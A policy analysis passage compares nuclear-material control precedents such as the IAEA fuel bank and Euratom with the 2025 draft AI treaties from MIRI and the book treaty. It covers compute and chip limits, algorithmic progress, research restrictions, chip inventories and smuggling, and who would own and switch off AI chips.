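The IAEA did eventually acquire its own store of uranium. Since October 2019 it has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel for power reactors, at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The reserve holds 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, which the IAEA says is enough to make fuel that would power a large city for three years. It is for countries that lose their normal supply and cannot buy fuel elsewhere. To qualify, a country needs a safeguards agreement covering all its peaceful nuclear material, and the IAEA's board must have no open questions about the country's compliance.

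The arrangement divides control in an unusual way. The IAEA owns the uranium and its cylinders, while a Kazakh company runs the store under a Kazakh license. The IAEA may fit its own locks and seals, and its staff have a permanent right of access. Other people need the Director General's consent to enter unless they are operating the store, carrying out safety inspections or dealing with an emergency, and the operator must record each such entry. Kazakhstan promises not to search, confiscate or expropriate the fuel, and the IAEA pays one euro a year for storage. Kazakhstan approved these terms in a law, *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2016).

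This goes beyond custody, since the IAEA has title to the fuel as well as the right to lock it up. It is still a modest precedent. The IAEA bought the uranium, so no government had to surrender anything, and the material would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb. The bank is also untested in a crisis. According to the plant, no country had requested any of the fuel since the bank opened (The Astana Times, *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*).

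### Euratom's title

Europe has a much larger example of international ownership in the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom. Six countries founded it in 1957, and all members of the European Union now belong to it. Under Article 86 of its founding treaty, Euratom owns the "special fissile materials", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, that its members and their companies produce or import and that come under its safeguards. Article 87 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives whoever properly possesses the material an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to safeguards, health and safety rules, and a supply agency's option to buy. A reactor operator can therefore use up fuel that Euratom owns.

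France and West Germany argued over Euratom's ownership of nuclear materials until January 1957. The following month, a conference of leaders settled the matter by limiting that ownership to special fissile materials, according to CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*. This arrangement was a weak control on weapons. Euratom's safeguards check that users do not divert material from its intended purpose, but they exclude material that a member has set aside for defense. France, a founding member, tested its first bomb in 1960.

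Britain's departure from Euratom showed that little depended on Euratom's legal title to nuclear material. World Nuclear News reported in *UK government charts legal route out of Euratom* that the British government proposed transferring ownership of the special materials in Britain to persons or undertakings. Those with the right to use the material kept that right under the withdrawal agreement. Euratom's power over trade is more practical. Its Supply Agency has the exclusive right to conclude contracts for nuclear materials from inside or outside the community, according to the UK Government's *Technical note on Existing contracts for the supply of nuclear material*. An authority that has to agree to each purchase can learn who is buying what, and can object, without owning the material.

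### Five questions for a draft treaty

A draft that promises "international control" could mean any of these arrangements. Five questions help to tell them apart:

1. Who holds legal title to the dangerous material or equipment?
2. Who operates it from day to day?
3. Who holds the keys, in the sense of being able to keep others physically away from it or stop them from using it?
4. What may nations not do at all, even under inspection?
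5. Does the international agency do the dangerous work itself?

| | 1946 plan | Euratom | Fuel bank | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | The Authority | Euratom, for special fissile materials | The IAEA | States and companies |
| Operation | The Authority | States and companies | A Kazakh company | States and companies |
| Keys | The Authority | States and companies | The IAEA, with exceptions for the operator, regulators and emergencies | States and companies, with IAEA seals to reveal tampering |
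| Forbidden to nations | Mining uranium, making bomb material, developing atomic weapons | Diverting material from its intended purpose | Seizing or searching the fuel | Acquiring nuclear weapons, except for the five recognized weapon states |
| Agency does dangerous work | Yes | No | No, it only stores reactor fuel | No |

Legal ownership is the least informative of the five. Euratom owns a great deal of plutonium, but power companies in France and Germany deal with it much as companies elsewhere deal with their own. Who holds the keys matters more. At Oskemen the IAEA can lock up fuel that somebody else looks after, whereas a seal at a national plant only lets inspectors discover later that someone has taken something. The host government could break the lock, but it would have to do so openly, and the fuel's low enrichment would give other governments some months to respond. A treaty on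 AI chips could likewise give ownership, daily operation and the power to switch the chips off to different parties.

The list of forbidden activities determines whether finding a plant is enough to prove a violation, as it would have been under the 1946 plan, or whether inspectors must also trace what passes through it.

If the agency does the dangerous work, it gains the expertise that the 1946 consultants thought inspectors would lack, but someone then has to watch the agency. The IAEA's Statute allows the IAEA to build its own plants, so it also makes IAEA inspectors responsible for checking that the organization is properly protecting its own nuclear material from military use.

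## Setting the limits: chips, training runs and research

The IAEA can set a significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kilograms because physics largely fixes how much a bomb needs. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to build superintelligence, as MIRI admits when it explains the limits in its draft. It argues for setting them low, just as a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead should brake. The draft limits computation because developers can estimate it before a training run starts. MIRI would rather limit what AI models can do, but developers can't measure that until they have trained the model, and by then it may be too late to contain it.

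### The numbers in the drafts

A chip treaty needs a limit on chips to determine which sites inspectors visit, and limits on training runs to determine what operators may do there. The book treaty and the MIRI agreement set the same limits. Both cover any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and require advance reports of runs above 10²² FLOP, along with the training code and supervised access to the data.

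A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful product. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and the training process rewards good results. The drafts also count any new training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models have public weights that no treaty could recall, but a treaty could keep people from changing them much.

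The definitions try to close loopholes. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on one task. Three servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would qualify. Developers also can't lower their operation count by using less precise numbers, because an 8-bit operation counts as a full operation.

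Earlier proposals chose different figures. ControlAI gives some in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for national governments that accompanies its *A Narrow Path*.

| Proposal | Oversight of training starts at | Ban on training starts at | Limit for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | No figure; states report large concentrations |
| ControlAI's brief | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure; bans certain abilities, including superintelligence | License above 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 100 H100s |
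| Book treaty and MIRI agreement | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | 16 H100-equivalents |

Miotti and Wasil chose a training limit of 10²⁴ operations in 2023, and the 2025 drafts use the same number, though the earlier draft counts 32-bit operations, so the limits are not quite identical. If algorithms improved threefold a year in between, as MIRI assumes, a run at that limit in 2025 could match one about nine times larger in 2023. Miotti and Wasil expected algorithms to improve and wanted states to meet every year to review the limit.

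The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* called eight chips clearly safe, half the treaty's limit of 16, according to a footnote to the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website. The drafters think 16 is probably safe for some time yet, and they did not go lower partly for practical reasons. According to the website's notes, governments could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips easily, but the search may become quite difficult below 100. The notes leave open a later cut to eight.

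These limits are strict by the standards of existing law. One reader of MIRI's explanation noted that the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for high-risk general models at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model at 10²⁶. But those laws use computation to pick out models for extra duties, as LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends. A threshold set too low subjects some harmless models to unnecessary scrutiny under those laws, but under a ban it would keep anyone from having them at all. If the ban's threshold is too high, the treaty fails at its main purpose.

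### Sixteen chips for two years

The limits for chips and for training work together. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit rate. Chips spend part of a real training run waiting for data, so Scher and colleagues assume that they achieve half of this, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then do

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

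At that speed, the largest unmonitored cluster could reach the reporting threshold of 10²² operations in about 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. MIRI notes that such a long run would be unprecedented and that someone might detect it.

The two-year figure holds only if inspectors find every cluster larger than 16 H100s. By the same arithmetic, a hidden cluster of 100 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under four months, and one of 1,000 in under 12 days. MIRI concedes that governments probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16.

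Neither 2025 draft has a rule for adding up the computation in a series of runs, so a developer might train a model for six days, save it, resume training, and claim to have stayed below 10²² FLOP each time. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* has a better rule, which counts all the computation that contributed to a model, including data preparation, fine-tuning and the work of other AI models whose output went into it. The essay's example ceiling, 10²⁷ FLOP, is far higher.

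### A limit that keeps shrinking

Better algorithms weaken all of these limits. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10²⁴ operations when the treaty begins. If it takes a third as many a year later, 16 chips can finish the training in eight months. To keep the two-year margin, the treaty body would have to cut the cluster limit to a third. If the operations needed fall by a factor of *r* each year, the equivalent limit after *t* years is 16 ÷ *r*ᵗ chips. The table applies this formula to MIRI's rate and to both ends of the two-to-six-times-a-year range in the *International AI Safety Report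 2026*.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Threefold (MIRI's figure) | 16 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Sixfold | 16 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.07 |

At MIRI's rate, the limit would fall below a single H100 within three years. Inspectors would then have to watch individual chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

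Recent estimates mostly suggest a faster fall. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold a year, though its own conservative calculation uses threefold. The estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) run from fourfold to eightfold depending on the method, but the uncertainty is large. One of the fourfold estimates has a 95% interval from onefold (no progress) to tenfold.

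Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), however, suggest that better algorithms help large runs much more than small ones. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress may have raised efficiency only 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold that ignored scale. If this holds in general, progress would slow as dangerous runs got smaller, and the cluster limit would fall less steeply than in the table. Relying on this would be rash, because the drafts ban runs a hundred million times larger than those of 10¹⁶ FLOP.

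In the same experiments, most of the measured gains came from just two changes, the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. If a treaty body lowered its limits by a steady amount every year, a single discovery could leave them too high. Scher and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of normal progress, and warn that another such advance could come with little notice.

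### Restricting research

MIRI proposes slowing the discoveries themselves. Article VIII of both drafts divides restricted research into "controlled" work, which may continue under government monitoring, and "banned" work, which nobody may fund, teach, publish or host. The restrictions cover research into better general training methods, methods for training across scattered sites, and better ways to design and make AI chips. Chips are included because a more efficient chip uses less electricity for the same work, which makes a secret data center easier to hide.

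The book treaty goes further, restricting all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning and any improvement in the efficiency of developing, deploying or using frontier models, which would include ways to make an existing chatbot cheaper to run. The MIRI agreement restricts training methods only if they would "significantly" raise capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computation needed, and it encourages research on applications such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis. These narrower limits would spare more useful science, but researchers often don't know how significant a method is until they have tried it, so officials would have to guess when judging many projects.

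The MIRI agreement also has a whitelist of techniques. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check the code against the list and approve the run in writing. MIRI expects the list to allow methods that existed before the agreement, so an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. The book treaty has no whitelist. If its agency doesn't answer a report within 30 days, the developer may go ahead.

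The consultants of 1946 rejected a ban on atomic research. Scher and colleagues agree that such bans are normally a bad idea, but defend this one on the grounds that AI capability comes from both computation and algorithms, so if a treaty limits only one, developers can keep advancing through the other. Their argument is hard to answer if the danger is as great as they believe. Someone who thinks the danger is much lower would see the ban as a large and certain loss of scientific freedom in exchange for protection against something unlikely.

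Since 1946, American law has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Scher and colleagues cite this rule as a model but acknowledge that the courts have never settled whether it is constitutional. In 1979 the government dropped a case against a publication that planned to reveal how a hydrogen bomb works, and the question never reached the Supreme Court.

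To enforce the limits on research, governments would interview researchers, monitor their employment and place auditors in some organizations. Under the book treaty, they would also monitor researchers' whereabouts, a provision that the MIRI agreement drops. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They also expect most researchers to obey the law, and think that losing funding and respectability would discourage many others. They answer the objection that all this would help authoritarian governments by arguing that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would concentrate power far more.

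They are less confident about small groups. A large secret project would need many researchers and chips, and intelligence agencies would probably notice it, but a few people looking for a different route to machine intelligence might need only ordinary computers. One reader of MIRI's explanation thought 10²⁰ FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100, might be enough for superintelligence. The reader argued that a limit that low would be impractical to enforce, so governments should choose a plan that doesn't depend on one. This is a sensible warning against relying on the treaty forever, but it doesn't show that a few years' delay would be worthless.

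### The limits and the models of late 2026

The computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that trend has continued since GPT-4 passed 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2023, the largest runs of late 2026 exceed 10²⁷, more than a thousand times the level at which the drafts ban training. Companies rarely publish how much computation they use, and newer models don't always use more, as GPT-5 shows.

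This gap makes the ban look more cautious than it is. In the 15 months since the book treaty appeared, algorithms would have become about four times as efficient if they improved threefold a year, and about nine times if they improved sixfold. A developer who obeyed the limit today could match a 2025 model that was trained with between 4 × 10²⁴ and 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and both were near the frontier in 2025. MIRI expected a delay of one or two years before any agreement and left some margin for it, but most of that margin may already be gone.

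Progress may also have sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before post-training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This doesn't translate directly into a new cluster limit, because bigger runs and better algorithms both lower the loss. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests a more ordinary cause in *gw's Shortform*, which is that OpenAI had trouble scaling up for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. Even if that is the cause, a treaty would have a problem with techniques that companies have developed but not yet used, because they would count as older than the agreement and the whitelist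 might allow them.

Some people in the industry now want to use loss as the limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies stop at agreed levels until they can understand and monitor their models better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who considers loss a better guide than computation, since much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computation more efficiently. A loss limit would automatically account for better algorithms, so the treaty body wouldn't have to keep revising it.

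But loss doesn't capture changes made in post-training, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability scale and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning (Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). The 2025 drafts do limit post-training. Inspectors also can't measure the loss of a model in a data center they haven't found, so a treaty that used loss would still need a limit on chips.

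Neither loss nor training FLOP measures what a finished model can do when it uses more computation to answer. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that AI laws rely on the assumption that larger training runs produce the most advanced models, while companies were turning to methods that use more computation at the answering stage. The drafts would permit existing models to use these methods. Scher and colleagues accepted this partly because, in August 2025, running the models then available did not seem likely to contribute much to creating superintelligence.

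That judgment now looks outdated. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. If so, a data center could do banned research while appearing to do permitted inference, and interviews with human researchers wouldn't reveal it. Scher and colleagues had warned that once models could automate much of AI development, a treaty would also need more invasive controls on inference. Governments that adopted the 2025 text now would probably have to add those controls from the start.

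### Chips and fissile material

Scher and colleagues compare their system to IAEA safeguards, because states could keep their chips if they accepted inspection. Like plutonium and enriched uranium, chips are hard to make and have both peaceful and dangerous uses. They are easier to control in one respect, because they are separate objects with serial numbers, while inspectors can only estimate how much plutonium a plant holds. The drafts require states to register their chips and keep counting broken ones until officials certify their destruction.

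Chips also wear out or become obsolete, typically within a few years, whereas plutonium lasts for millennia. If governments controlled production, a hidden stock of chips would gradually become less useful. But better algorithms could easily cancel this benefit. If half the chips in a secret store failed over five years while the computation needed for a dangerous model fell by two-thirds each year, the store would end up about 120 times as useful for building one.

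The analogy with atomic control is weakest on switching from permitted to forbidden work. A government that wants to make a bomb from reactor fuel needs an enrichment or extraction plant and, by the IAEA's estimates, between one month and a year. The operator of an AI data center needs different software and sometimes faster connections between the chips. Diverting plutonium also reduces the stock, whereas a forbidden training run leaves every chip in place and produces a file that the operator can copy. Inspectors can therefore count the chips correctly and still learn little about how they have been used. They also have little time to find out, because a declared data center with 100,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours.

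## Finding the chips and gathering them into declared facilities

Every limit in the 2025 drafts depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are. Article V of the MIRI agreement gives each state 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find every covered cluster on its territory and bring it into a declared facility. The book treaty's Article V has the same aim.

### The duties in Article V

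By the same deadline, each state would send the agreement's technical body a register of its covered clusters, then update it at least every 90 days. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, any serial numbers, and the equipment that connects the chips.

A state that wanted to move AI chips, even between two of its own cities, would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for the technical body's approval. Inspectors could watch the move, and the body could demand records of who held the chips at each step. In an emergency, the state could move the chips first and report the move as soon as practicable. Broken and surplus chips would still count until officials certified that they had been destroyed, since otherwise an owner could write off good chips as scrap and install them somewhere else.

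The draft by Scher and colleagues would let sets of up to 16 H100s stay where they are, unmonitored. To prevent abuse of this exemption, it bars states from breaking up larger clusters to get under the limit or rotating small ones between sites. States would also have to make reasonable efforts to notice when somebody buys enough loose chips to build a new cluster, but would not have to register every sale.

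Data centers with more than 10,000 H100s could generally stay where they are if their operators could secure them and fit monitoring equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move into shared facilities, and their owners would use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues give no general rule for sizes in between. They don't consider the move a great burden because cloud computing customers already work this way. But a hospital or laboratory may have bought its own machines to keep its data in the building. The rule would therefore disrupt small owners most, although large owners have most of the chips.

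Governments could reduce the disruption by starting early. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests offering tax incentives or help with infrastructure to universities and startups that put their chips in large data centers now. It also advises against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, where verification would be much harder.

Inspectors would need to reach the sites quickly, so the MIRI agreement suggests that each site be at most 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. The agreement doesn't limit the number of sites, but the technical body could make a state merge them if there were too many to monitor. In practice, the number would depend on how many inspectors the body could afford.

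### Finding clusters of different sizes

Each government has to find chips that private owners haven't reported, and other governments have to make sure it isn't hiding chips of its own. To find private chips, a government can search buildings, send undercover officers to buy and sell chips, and order owners to report their clusters. It won't use these powers to expose its own secret program, so foreign governments would have to rely on satellites, spies, sales records, informants and the right to demand an inspection of a suspicious site.

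Large data centers are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the transmission lines, substations and waste heat. An operator could bury the lines, but satellites would probably detect the digging. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors also visit aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of power, in case somebody has turned one into a data center.

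A cluster of 100 H100s draws only 70 kilowatts, and a cluster of 16 draws about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home electric car charger. Investigators would have to find clusters this small through documents and people. Chipmakers and server companies know whom they sold to, and cooling technicians know where they have worked. Governments could also buy chips from their owners or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them into declared facilities. Another method is to add location tracking to the chips' built-in software and bundle it with security updates, but an owner who wanted to hide chips could refuse the updates.

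The table combines the drafters' view of what governments can find with the timetable in an appendix to the MIRI agreement.

| Cluster size in H100s | Time to reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP | Can governments find it? | Under monitoring by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easily | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Perhaps with difficulty below this size | Day 100 |
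| 16 | 2 years | With difficulty | Year 2 |

Starting with the largest clusters makes sense because they are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. But the two-year timetable conflicts with the agreement's text, which gives states 120 days to find and consolidate everything above 16 H100s. A state that followed the timetable would be in breach for more than a year and a half. During the two years, an undiscovered cluster of just under 100 H100s could complete about six training runs at the banned level. The notes on the If Anyone Builds It website discuss writing staged deadlines into the treaty itself, with the largest sites due within 10 days and those above 10,000 chips within another 30, and the risk that this would give states more opportunities to hide chips.

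Even the first stage might take longer than planned. Governments could locate the big data centers in days or weeks, but might have to build more space before moving the smaller clusters in.

Scher and colleagues expect informants to be especially useful to foreign inspectors. They argue that states would sign such an agreement only if many people feared AI, so some staff on a secret project would probably want to report it. This is plausible for a company, but less so for a military program in a country that treats talking to foreign inspectors as treason.

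### Smuggled chips

Sales records identify the first buyer, who may have resold the chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the rules. American officials secretly put tracking devices in some shipments that they suspected would end up in China illegally, according to a Reuters investigation summarized in Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments to see if they ended up in China* (2025). They tracked only selected shipments under investigation, to build cases against smugglers.

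Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025, a tenfold range that is a poor starting point for an inventory. The upper figure is nearly as large as an estimate of Chinese companies' total stock at the end of that year, about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, which Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes from the New York Times. Under a treaty, China could order the owners of smuggled chips to declare them, but American sales records wouldn't show whether the declarations were complete.

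Newer American rules should improve the records. The Trump administration introduced them in January 2026 as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chipmakers must verify who their customers are and show that those customers verify their own customers. They must also certify that the places where the chips end up are physically secure. Plan A would also require chip factories, buyers and data centers to be registered and inspected, and would require government permission for resale. The blog compares this to American controls on addictive medicines, which involve a lot of paperwork but haven't created a surveillance state. The comparison is reasonable for the large firms that own most of the chips, but finding the last few small clusters would take more intrusive methods, such as interviews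 and undercover operations.

### What a 1% undercount leaves outside

Nobody has an exact count of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, builds its estimates from company earnings, disclosures and press reports. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. The other 4 million reflect an assumed three-month delay between sale and operation. A treaty would also have to cover these idle chips, which would be especially easy to divert because they are in transit or storage and use no power.

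If inspectors missed 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents, 200,000 would remain outside the system. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, these chips could reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 84 minutes and complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest runs of late 2026, in about 58 days.

The danger from missing chips depends on how widely they are scattered. Satellites would almost certainly find 200,000 H100s in one building, which would draw at least 140 megawatts. If the chips were split into 2,000 separate clusters of 100, they would be much harder to find but also much harder to use together. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest successful training run across scattered sites has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. But if frontier runs now use about 10²⁷ FLOP, 0.1% of that is 10²⁴, the level at which the drafts ban training.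 Scattering the chips would therefore make it much harder to match the leading companies, but may not seriously hinder a training run large enough to break the treaty.

A given percentage undercount also misses more chips as the total grows. World capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's findings. If that has continued, the total is now about 60 million H100-equivalents, and a 1% undercount would miss 600,000, enough for a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in less than three weeks.

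Outside estimates are far too rough to reveal a gap of this size. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates its Nvidia figures as the most certain and its Amazon figures, which rest on indirect evidence, as the least. It also converts chips into H100-equivalents by their speed with 8-bit numbers, while the drafts' basic definition uses 16-bit numbers, so two careful counts of the same chips could produce different totals. Inspectors would need manufacturers' records of each chip.

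Watching only the famous AI companies wouldn't be enough. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a quarter of those in operation.

### Why Plan A accepts some hidden chips

Plan A argues that its target of tracing 98.5% of existing chips is feasible because most chips are in huge data centers, and investigators can trace most of the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice group, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centers that states could declare, according to the summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

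The remaining 1.5% is an allowance for cheating. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post about the plan's open questions, quotes the underlying estimate. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which falls within that range only if the world has more than 100 million, so the estimate assumes a much larger stock than today's. The AI Futures Project adds that the median doesn't allow for the chance that someone later detects the covert project.

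Astral Codex Ten reports the project's calculation that a secret program with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI rapidly improves itself. The open projects would have far more chips and stay ahead. The same reader asked what would stop the secret program from rediscovering algorithms that everyone else had agreed not to use. In response to a related question, the project said that algorithms spread to secret programs but chips don't, so Plan A lets the open projects add chips while heavily limiting progress in algorithms. This answers only part of the objection, since a secret program could also do its own research. The post says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

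The MIRI agreement leaves less room for hidden chips. Under a halt, no open projects would be advancing, so a secret program with 200,000 H100s would soon be the most advanced in the world. Scher and colleagues therefore want a nearly complete inventory, but they concede that consolidation may not provide enough assurance if a government deliberately undermines it.

Nuclear inspectors face the same problem when a country first declares its material. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 after secretly building and dismantling six bombs. IAEA inspectors had to work through years of operating records from its enrichment plant to judge whether it had declared all the uranium the plant had made. South Africa, unlike North Korea, cooperated. Chips are easier to trace in one respect, because most countries import them and foreign sellers have their own records. For chips that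 China makes itself, American inspectors would depend on Chinese factory records, much as the IAEA depended on South African ones.

### Monitoring new production

If the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, today's chips will make up less than a tenth of it in two years. Some people therefore argue that a treaty could monitor only new chips. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The treaty would have to find old chips and monitor new ones at the same time, because at that rate capacity would grow by almost half during the 120 days that states have to find the chips they already possess.

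Under Article VI of the MIRI agreement, inspectors would monitor the production of the main processor and of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need in large amounts. They would then track the chips through testing, packaging, assembly into servers, sale and delivery until they were installed in a declared facility. If inspectors couldn't monitor a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips.

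Tracking chip production is practical because so few factories are involved. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). According to the production notes on the If Anyone Builds It website, most AI chips use versions of a single TSMC manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants can run, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could compare memory shipments with processor production. If the memory makers shipped enough for a million chips and the processor plants reported 800,000, inspectors would need an explanation for the difference. The same plants also make phone processors, but inspectors could tell AI chips apart by their large memory and their specialized circuits for the arithmetic that AI uses.

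Chip design is less concentrated than manufacturing. Nvidia accounts for just over 60% of total AI computing power, and Google and Amazon for most of the rest. Shipments of Google's chips through its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. That is a tenth of everything the industry had sold by the end of 2025. Inspectors at the factories would find these chips, which would all be missing from Nvidia's records.

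China's own chip industry is the main exception to this concentration, though it is still far behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That is still a great many chips for a treaty that counts them in groups of 16. American inspectors would need access to Chinese factories, and China would want equal access to TSMC's plants and to American companies' records.

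Monitoring also wouldn't stop a state from lawfully building up a large stock of declared chips and then leaving the treaty with them. The MIRI agreement would therefore let its governing council cap yearly production at enough to replace old chips and allow modest growth. If monitoring failed, the drafters would fall back on banning new AI chips altogether, which would also mean losing whatever useful work those chips would have done. Inspectors would still have to visit the factories to check that they made only other kinds of chips.

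## Who owns, holds and runs the chips

A treaty that puts chips in declared facilities must also specify who owns them, who runs them and who can stop them. The 1946 plan would have given all three roles to one international authority. The AI proposals divide the roles in different ways, and the treaties drafted in 2025 leave most of them with the chips' present owners.

### Owners keep title

Scher and colleagues write that consolidation under the MIRI agreement "does not require that governments take ownership of chips", and the notes to the book treaty use the same words. A company with a large data center would keep ownership and possession of its chips, while the owner of a small cluster would keep ownership but lose possession when the chips moved to a shared facility. The treaty body would not own the chips in either case.

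This assurance comes from the drafters' commentary. Article V itself requires only that covered clusters be in declared facilities and open to monitoring, so a government could comply by leaving the chips with companies or by taking them. For the United States, Scher and colleagues mention eminent domain, the power to take private property for public purposes with compensation. Governments could also buy small clusters. Either method would nationalize the chips and move the treaty further from the 1946 plan, whose drafters wanted above all to keep dangerous plants away from national governments.

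On paper, a state's ownership of AI chips under the MIRI agreement would also depend on its remaining a member and following the rules. Article I allows only member states to "own or operate AI chips" that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. The governing council could order a state that broke the rules to give up hardware, and a state that left would have to hand over its covered clusters or permanently disable them.

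### Who can switch the chips off

The owners' staff would control the chips from day to day. Inspectors would be on site continuously, but mainly to watch, as IAEA inspectors do with cameras and seals. But under Article VII of the MIRI agreement, if the technical body can't verify what the chips are doing, the operator must power them off, and inspectors then check that they stay off. The body may also adopt remote deactivation, which would "allow the Executive Council to disable chips if compliance cannot be verified".

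Remote deactivation would move the agreement from the safeguards model toward the custody model, because outsiders could stop the chips as well as report on them. It would be weakest against the United States and China, the two states that matter most. They would be the council's only members at first, and because the council would act by consensus, either could block a shutdown of its own chips.

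Secure controls on chips aren't ready either. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that these would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions available in months, and they knew of no significant progress in the following year. They hope engineers could then add the controls to existing chips within one to two years. Until then, a government that expelled the inspectors would still have working chips.

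Outsiders would have the least control at military and intelligence data centers. The MIRI agreement lets sensitive sites use more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Governments would probably refuse to sign without this concession, but a government that planned to break the treaty could do so most easily at these sites.

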